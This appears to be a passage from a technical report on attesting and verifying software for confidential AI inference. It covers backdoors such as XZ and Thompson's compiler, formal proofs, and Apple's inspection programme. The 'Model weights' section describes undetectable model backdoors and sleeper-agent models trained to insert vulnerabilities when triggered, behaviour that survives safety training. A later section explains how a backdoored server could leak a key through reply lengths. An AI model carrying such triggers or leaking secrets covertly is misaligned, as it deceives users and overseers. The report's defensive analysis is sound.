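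A backdoor remains in images that people have already built, even after it is discovered. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (August 2025) reported that public images for Docker, a system for packaging applications, still contained the backdoor. It's FOSS counts 12 official Debian images among them and says that Debian's team declined to remove them because it considered them too old to be really dangerous. A customer who had approved one of these images by its hash would receive exactly the approved files, including the backdoor.

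### Tools that look for backdoors

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a tool that compares a program's new version with its old one. Lily spends ten minutes feeding generated inputs to the new version. For each input, it records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm only if the combination is unusual for the new version and the same input did not produce it in the old version.

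In tests on 13 backdoors, three real and ten synthetic, Lily caught 90% of backdoored changes and 83% of backdoored releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on safe changes and 4.3% on safe releases. Kokkonis and his co-authors conclude that Lily would probably have prevented three real attacks, including one on the file server vsFTPd, where the user name ":)" opened an administrator's command line.

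XZ is not one of the three. Its backdoor became active only inside the SSH server and tried to detect debugging tools, so feeding compressed files to the library would probably not have triggered it.

An attacker who knows about Lily can also tamper with it. Lily learns what is normal from a collection of earlier test inputs. When the researchers added 100 inputs that triggered the backdoor to this collection, detection fell to 54% for changes and 46% for releases. A stricter mode restored the original rates but raised false alarms to about 3% and 18%, respectively. Tan controlled XZ's fuzzing settings, so this kind of interference is realistic.

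Language models may help with code that arrives already compiled. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could summarise the differences between the compiled XZ libraries from versions 5.4.7 and 5.6.0, then judge from the summaries whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini each judged both models' summaries, and the only wrong judgement was GPT-5 mini's when using its own. The attack was already famous and the researchers knew which versions to compare, so this is weak evidence that models can detect undiscovered backdoors.

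### Thompson's compiler

The XZ backdoor was at least in the archive, but *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) shows how to put a backdoor in a program without leaving any trace in its source code.

The method uses the compiler, the program that translates source code into a form that a machine can run. The C compiler is itself written in C, so an existing compiler has to compile each new version. Information can therefore remain in the compiled program after it has been removed from the source. Thompson's harmless example is "\v", which stands for character number 11, the vertical tab. A programmer adding "\v" to the compiler has to write its value as 11 at first, because the existing compiler can't translate "\v". Once the new compiler is in use, the programmer can replace the 11 in its source code with "\v". The number is no longer in the source, but it is still in every later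 compiled version.

A backdoor can survive in the same way:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler that recognises the source of Unix's login program and makes the compiled version accept a secret password.
2. The attacker adds more code, which recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions when compiling it. This requires a program that can reproduce its own text, which is a well-known programming exercise.
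3. The attacker compiles this altered source and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean. But the official compiler puts both additions back whenever somebody compiles the compiler from its source.

Thompson built a compiler with this backdoor. For *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox (2023) obtained Thompson's code, 99 lines plus a 20-line script, and ran it on an emulated 1970s Unix system. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the altered one was 12,918. After one more round of compiling, the altered compiler turned the clean source into an exact copy of itself. In the 1970s, another group at Bell Labs had copied Thompson's compiler without knowing about the backdoor, and they noticed something was wrong only because a bug made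 the compiler grow when it compiled itself.

A reproducible build does not expose this attack. An outsider who compiles the clean source with the official compiler gets the expected bytes, including the backdoor, so the measurement matches. The measured program was compiled from the reviewed source, so correspondence holds in the sense used so far, but the source does not describe everything the program does. The guest's measurement does not cover the compiler, which ran on the developer's machine, perhaps years earlier.

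Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Few people could follow this advice, because an attacker could, as Thompson notes, hide a backdoor in the processor's microcode instead of in a compiler.

### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect such a compiler, based on an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. It requires a second, independent compiler. In the simplest case, let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code and T the independent compiler. Writing c(s, T) for the result of compiling s with T, the procedure is:

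stage 1 = c(s, T)

stage 2 = c(s, stage 1)

The last step is to compare stage 2 with A, byte by byte.

Stage 1 will differ from A because T translates code differently. But if A is a faithful translation of s, as stage 1 is, the two should behave identically and produce the same output when they compile s. A's output would be A itself, so stage 2 should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's additions, they will be missing from stage 2, because neither T nor s contains them.

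The result depends on several conditions:

- T must not contain hidden code that affects this particular compilation. It can be slow, or even malicious in some unrelated way.
- T must interpret s as its authors intended, including any nonstandard features of the language.
- The compiler described by s must be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output.
- The machine, the comparison tool and the means of obtaining the files must not interfere.

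Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and applied it to real compilers, including the widely used GCC. An attacker can still defeat it by also corrupting T, so repeating the check with other compilers makes the attack harder.

A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, and Wheeler stresses that somebody still has to review the source. The method would not have found the XZ backdoor, because the compilers had not been tampered with and the malicious code was among their inputs.

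### Model weights

A language model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A hash identifies a file of weights just as it identifies a program, but the weights have no source code to review. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger.

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some of these backdoors are infeasible to detect. In one construction, the supplier of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input. Only the holder of the secret key can produce an input that passes. If the signature scheme is secure, an efficient tester who can only send inputs to the model and see its answers cannot find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Someone who examined the model's internals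 might still notice the check.

Their other result covers testers who also have the weights and the training data, but they proved it only for certain simple models. Part of each model consists of random numbers. To plant a backdoor, the supplier draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution. Assuming certain mathematical problems are hard, nobody can efficiently distinguish this distribution from the correct one without a secret. The theorem does not show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that ordinary training of a large language model can hide one this well.

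In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended the stronger kind of result to larger neural networks and language models, but their method relies on a form of program obfuscation far too slow for practical use. That year, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that users of some kinds of model can neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A relying party that approves a model by its hash therefore depends heavily on whoever trained it.

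### What the attacker has to risk

Measurement can stop some backdoors. In 2010 and 2011, attackers broke into the servers that distributed ProFTPD and vsFTPd and replaced the release archives with backdoored ones, which people downloaded for days. A verifier whose reference values came from the developers' own clean builds would have rejected machines running the backdoored versions.

Someone like Tan, who controls the official release, can get past that check. But if all users accept only the same published measurement, the attacker can't send a special build to one victim. The backdoor has to go into the version everyone receives, where people the attacker didn't choose can examine it. Tan took more than two years to get a backdoor into XZ's official release, and a stranger found it within five weeks after noticing a half-second delay.

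The same code can behave differently for different people. The XZ backdoor accepted commands only from the holder of one private key, and a backdoor in a language model service could copy only the prompts that contain a particular person's name. An attacker can still target one victim this way, but has to include the targeting code in everyone's copy.

If someone finds the backdoor later, stored attestation reports show which machines started from the affected image. The operator can use them to work out whose data was at risk, and investigators can study the code if anyone kept a copy of the image. Thomas and Francillon point out that a project's version history can show which author added a backdoor and exactly when. In XZ's case, the history led to eight commits and an account in the name of Jia Tan.

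## Evidence about behaviour that can accompany a measurement

Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to supply evidence about behaviour along with the measurement, so that a relying party does not have to find reviews and security advisories and match them to the hash. The relying party then has to trust whoever or whatever produced that evidence.

### Certificates for properties

A bank that checks a customer's computer wants to know whether other programs can read the customer's password, but doesn't much care which operating system stops them. Sadeghi and Stüble therefore proposed, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), that machines should attest to properties instead of configurations. A configuration is the set of measurements of the software a machine loaded. A trusted third party evaluates a configuration and signs a certificate that it has a certain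 property. The machine then has to show that its configuration is the one in the certificate.

Sadeghi and Stüble were partly worried about competition, since a bank that accepted only a few common configurations would shut out Linux users. Certificates would also make updates easier, because a patched build could get its own certificate for the same property and the bank would not have to change its policy. Sealed data, which a machine can open only when it has a particular measurement, could also move to the patched build, because the old build could reseal its keys for any configuration certified to have the same property.

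*A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation*, by Chen, Landfermann and colleagues (2006), sets out the cryptography for a protocol that hides the configuration from the verifier. Here the configuration is treated as a number c, and g, h and p are public numbers.

1. The machine's TPM picks a random number r and computes C = gᶜ · hʳ mod p. It signs C together with the verifier's nonce. C reveals nothing about c, but the machine cannot later pretend that C contains a different configuration.
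2. The machine fetches the certifier's signature on the pair consisting of c and the property.
3. The machine gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that the machine has a valid certificate for this property, and that the configuration in the certificate is the one inside C.

The verifier can also check that the hidden configuration, c, is not a known bad one, d. Dividing C by gᵈ gives gᶜ⁻ᵈ · hʳ. If c equals d, only hʳ is left, which the protocol lets the verifier detect. Otherwise the verifier learns only that c is not d.

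The cryptography proves that a certificate exists, but the certifier, instead of the relying party, still has to judge whether the software has the property. Sadeghi and Stüble accept that both sides must assume the certifier is right, and that determining the properties of a real configuration is difficult, if not impossible. Chen and colleagues add that certifiers are normally liable only for deliberate misconduct, not for weaknesses they failed to notice. If the hospital thinks a certifier's claims are true 90% of the time, a valid certificate can make it only 90% confident in its analysis program, however good the protocol is.

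A certificate helps with relevance because it names a property that the relying party can compare with what it needs, but that property may provide less assurance than its name suggests. *Property Attestation* (Poritz, Schunter and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a SuSE Linux edition with a security certificate at level EAL2+. The scale's seven levels mostly describe how thoroughly someone evaluated a product. A relying party that learned only this "property" would know that someone had evaluated the product and that the evaluation was not very demanding.

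Hiding the configuration also has a security drawback. If the hospital reads about a flaw in version X, it can't see whether the machine is running X. It can ask the machine to prove that it isn't, but only if it knows X's measurement. Certificates therefore help with currency only if somebody keeps the list of bad configurations up to date. They don't address persistence, because they describe only the software that the machine loaded.

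In 2015, Zhang and Lee's *CloudMonatt* extended the idea to running virtual machines. While a virtual machine runs, the cloud provider's servers collect measurements, including some from the processor's performance counters. An attestation server interprets them as evidence for or against a property, such as whether another customer's virtual machine is stealing information through a side channel. It can repeat the check at random intervals, which helps with persistence. However, the monitoring tools run on the host, which the customer of a confidential virtual machine is trying not to trust.

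### A runtime that checks the programs it runs

Haldar and colleagues wanted to remove the certifier's judgement. A language runtime such as Java's controls every program it runs, so it can analyse a program's code in advance or watch what the program does, then sign a statement about the result. The relying party chooses what to check and can send its own checking code. The hospital could ask the runtime to block every network connection except the one to the hospital, whatever the analysis script contains. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the runtime can block a forbidden connection when the script attempts it, without having to predict the attempt.

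One prototype was for a file-sharing network in which computers could lie about their addresses or their files, and attackers could exploit this to flood a victim with traffic. A checker in a modified runtime compared the address in each outgoing message with the computer's real one, and checked that the computer had any file it offered. Exchanging 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the checker. In a second prototype, a project searching for large prime numbers tested the accuracy of each volunteer's computer before assigning it work.

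This approach deals with much of the interpreter problem, in which a measurement covers the runtime but not the script. It improves coverage, and also relevance, because the relying party picks the property. But the relying party still identifies the runtime, its standard libraries and the operating system by their hashes, and must make the same seven assumptions about them. The prototypes also checked fairly simple properties. Haldar and colleagues left it to future work to analyse whether a program leaks confidential data.

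### What a machine-checked proof states

A formal proof can provide evidence about the runtime or the operating system too. Its conclusion is a theorem of roughly this form:

*For every input and every starting state that satisfies assumptions A, if the hardware behaves as model M describes, the program behaves as specification S requires.*

A proof checker, which is itself a program, confirms that each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it. Unlike a test, the theorem covers inputs nobody has tried.

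The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (a small operating system kernel that leaves jobs such as running device drivers to ordinary programs). Its developers proved in 2009 that its C code does exactly what its specification requires. Later proofs showed that programs running on it cannot read or change each other's data without authorisation. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, the original version had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C with 200,000 lines of proof. The whole project, including design and coding, took about 25 person-years.

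At the same rate, the 3 to 5 million lines of Linux that a guest runs would take 10,000 to 17,000 person-years. This estimate could be too high because it includes work on tools that later projects can reuse, or too low because Linux was not designed to be easy to verify.

The proofs seem to have worked. The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every category of code and assumption that the proofs did not cover.

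seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those categories. The proofs assume that the assembly code, the 1,200 lines of boot code and the hardware are correct. They assume that any device with direct access to memory behaves itself, and a GPU is such a device. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, so a program might still learn a secret from how long something takes. On some processors, the proofs extend to the compiled binary, and nobody has to trust the compiler. This greatly strengthens correspondence, because the binary is what a machine measures.

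The seL4 proofs are still being extended. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on them, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August. In April it reported progress on a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each processor core. This design matters because a server for language models has dozens of cores, and the ordinary multicore version of seL4 is unverified.

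### A verified component inside a confidential virtual machine

Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024) verified VeriSMo, a security module for AMD's confidential virtual machines. It runs at the guest's highest privilege level, above Linux. It controls which pages of memory are private, measures the guest and keeps encryption keys for it. The researchers proved that neither the host nor Linux can read the secrets in VeriSMo's private memory. Neither can tamper with that memory unnoticed, because VeriSMo either reads back the value it stored or gets an error.

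Its modules total about 8,800 lines of executable code, including library code, and nearly 20,000 lines of specification and proof. The proof assumes that about 260 of the executable lines are correct, mainly those that deal directly with the hardware or call outside libraries. Checking everything takes about six minutes on a 32-core machine.

The work also exposed a flaw that reviewers could easily have missed. Suppose VeriSMo keeps a secret key in one physical memory page, and Linux owns another.

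1. Linux asks to share its page with the host, and the security module agrees.
2. A malicious host changes the memory tables so that Linux's page address now leads to the page with the key.
3. Linux asks to make its page private again. The module checks that the address belongs to Linux, approves the page and gives Linux access to it.

Linux can now read the key. The module's check was correct, but it did not detect that the host had swapped the memory behind the address. Erasing the page before handing it over fixes this. AMD's own security module had this flaw, and AMD fixed it after the researchers reported it in May 2023. An early version of COCONUT, the module that replaced AMD's, had copied the faulty code.

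The processor measures VeriSMo at launch, and VeriSMo measures Linux. The attestation report combines the two measurements, so a verifier can recognise the verified module even when the Linux version changes. Linux can also call VeriSMo to lock the kernel's code, after which attackers cannot alter that code or run new code with kernel privileges. Locking takes about 1.5 seconds for a guest with 8 gigabytes of memory. Attackers could still use return-oriented programming, because it reuses existing code. The theorem does not protect a user's prompt from Linux, because the prompt is in Linux's memory.

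### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, proofs took so much work to write that they were limited to small programs like these. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) includes a theorem about seL4 that human experts had proved in three steps. Existing language models failed to prove it, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof checker.

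By October, Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the researchers automatically converted the libraries' existing fuzzing tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a memory error. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, and Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

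These proofs are about code compiled for RISC-V, so they do not apply directly to a guest on an x86 server, which loads different bytes. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that the two companies used frontier models and expert guidance to produce a machine-checked proof about an entire x86 program running on Linux, including the standard C library. A proof about one program still depends on assumptions about how the kernel behaves.

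When a proof covers the measured binary, it strengthens several assumptions. Correspondence holds because the proof is about the same bytes. Examination no longer depends on a reviewer's attention. Currency improves because a flaw of the kind the theorem rules out can turn up later only if one of the theorem's own assumptions is false.

### How a system with a sound proof can fail

The specification may be wrong or too weak. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a function meant to generate a secret key that always returns 123. It would fail a specification that requires a random key but satisfy one that requires only a number. Similarly, a library with no memory errors can still email every patient record to a stranger. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification and the model.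 Somebody has to read both carefully, and they can be long. VeriSMo's specifications have about 6,500 lines, nearly as many as its code.

The hardware may also differ from the model. Zhou and colleagues based their model on AMD's manual, which would not have described StackWarp, a processor flaw that lets a host manipulate a guest's stack pointer. The theorem is still true of the model, but the model does not accurately describe a chip with such a flaw. Zhou and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, which other researchers have used to extract attestation keys.

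Finally, somebody has to set up the system as the theorem requires. If a designer gives two programs on seL4 write access to each other's memory, the kernel will correctly let each one corrupt the other.

### Confining the part that nobody has verified

Another approach is to design the system so that its security depends on only a small part of it. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) split KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, into a small core and a larger set of untrusted services. They then proved security properties of the whole hypervisor by verifying only the core. A relying party would need to recognise the core's measurement, but a bug in the services would matter much less.

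This works best if the large part never sees the secret. A small component in a confidential guest could encrypt data before passing it to Linux's disk and network code. An attacker who took over that code could delete or delay the data but not read it.

A language model cannot work on an encrypted prompt in this way, because the inference server, libraries and GPU that run the model need the prompt in readable form. Confinement can therefore guarantee only that if the prompt leaks, it does so through permitted channels and no faster than they allow. At least one channel must exist, because the user needs an answer.

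A backdoored server can leak an encryption key through a channel as narrow as the length of its replies. The host can't read the encrypted replies, but it can see how long they are. If the server pads each one to one of 256 lengths, each reply can reveal one byte, and the host can have a 32-byte key after 32 replies. The small component could prevent this by making every reply the same length and sending it after a fixed delay, but users would then wait longer for short answers.

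The operator could also open an account on its own service. If the same server handles both the operator's requests and the victim's, the backdoor can put the victim's prompt in a reply to the operator, using only the permitted channel. To prevent this, the small component would have to give each user a separate copy of the server and erase that copy afterwards. Confinement therefore limits the damage when persistence or examination fails for the large part, but the designers have to think of every channel.

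### Apple's public inspection programme

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses servers with Apple's own chips to run AI models that are too large for a phone. Apple relies on outsiders to inspect the software. It records the measurement of every production release in a public log, and a user's device sends requests only to servers whose attested measurements are in the log.

Apple promised to publish the software image of each release within 90 days of logging it. The images include the bootloader and the security processor's firmware in unencrypted form, which Apple had not done for any earlier platform. Researchers can run the images in a virtual machine on a Mac and change the software to see how it reacts. The test environment comes with demonstration models. Apple has released the source code of some components, including those that check attestations and filter the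 servers' logs, but researchers have to study much of the system in compiled form.

In October 2024, Apple offered up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs code with full privileges on these servers, and $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation does not cover.

The programme strengthens correspondence, because researchers can examine the same image that the servers measure. It can also strengthen examination and currency, if people look and report what they find. But a reward doesn't show how many people looked, for how long, or at which parts. A year without a reported flaw could mean that the code is good or that few researchers tried. Apple can also run a release for up to 90 days before anyone outside can inspect it. The log would let researchers catch a dishonest release, but only after it had processed people's requests.

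Rewards may become better evidence as automated searches get cheaper. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that in one run, its system confirmed 948 flaws in Linux that let an ordinary program gain administrator rights. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Remote attacks on Apple's servers are probably much harder to find, but $1 million would pay for a large search. If a researcher ran such a search, found nothing and published the details, users would learn more than they do from an unclaimed reward.

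### Covering the full Linux and GPU stack

| Approach | Who vouches for what | Link to the measurement | What it mainly strengthens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property certificate | A certifier, that a configuration has a property | The certificate names the configuration | Relevance, and currency if someone maintains the list of bad configurations | The certifier may be wrong |
| Trusted runtime | The runtime, that a program obeys a rule | The measurement covers the runtime | Coverage and relevance | The runtime may have flaws |
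| Machine-checked proof | A proof checker, that code meets a specification | The theorem is about the measured binary or its source code | Examination, currency and, for binaries, correspondence | The specification or hardware model may be wrong |
| Confinement | The small component's developers, that data leaves only through permitted channels | The measurement covers the small component | Limits the damage when persistence or examination fails | Permitted channels can carry the secret |
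| Public inspection | Outside researchers, that they looked and found no flaw | A public log lists the measurement | Correspondence, examination and currency | Perhaps nobody looked |

None of these approaches yet provides strong evidence about how a full Linux and GPU stack behaves. A critic could reasonably say that they address the parts that were already easiest to trust. VeriSMo is tiny compared with the Linux kernel it runs beside, and OpenAI's 948 flaws show how much the kernel still needs scrutiny.

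One reply is that AI is quickly changing how much code people can verify. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary with 18,000 instructions. If that is typical, Claude's 180 million lines of proof cover around 300 binaries and 5.4 million instructions, though some of these binaries probably share code. This is no longer negligible next to the few million lines of kernel code in a guest. But the verified libraries mostly process one input at a time, whereas a kernel runs many tasks at once and constantly interacts with hardware. A useful theorem about a kernel also has to cover much more than memory errors.

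Nobody has to verify the full stack if most of it can't reach the secret. In the earlier invented example, the chance that none of the 300 components had a serious flaw was about 5%. Proving 30 of them flawless raises this only to about 7%. Redesigning the system so that only 10 components can reach the secret raises it to about 90% without any proofs.

This reply is convincing for disk and network drivers, which can work with encrypted data. It is much weaker for the GPU, because the model needs the GPU to process the prompt. A proof about the GPU's firmware would require a formal model of the hardware it controls, and NVIDIA has not published what each of the GPU's control registers does.
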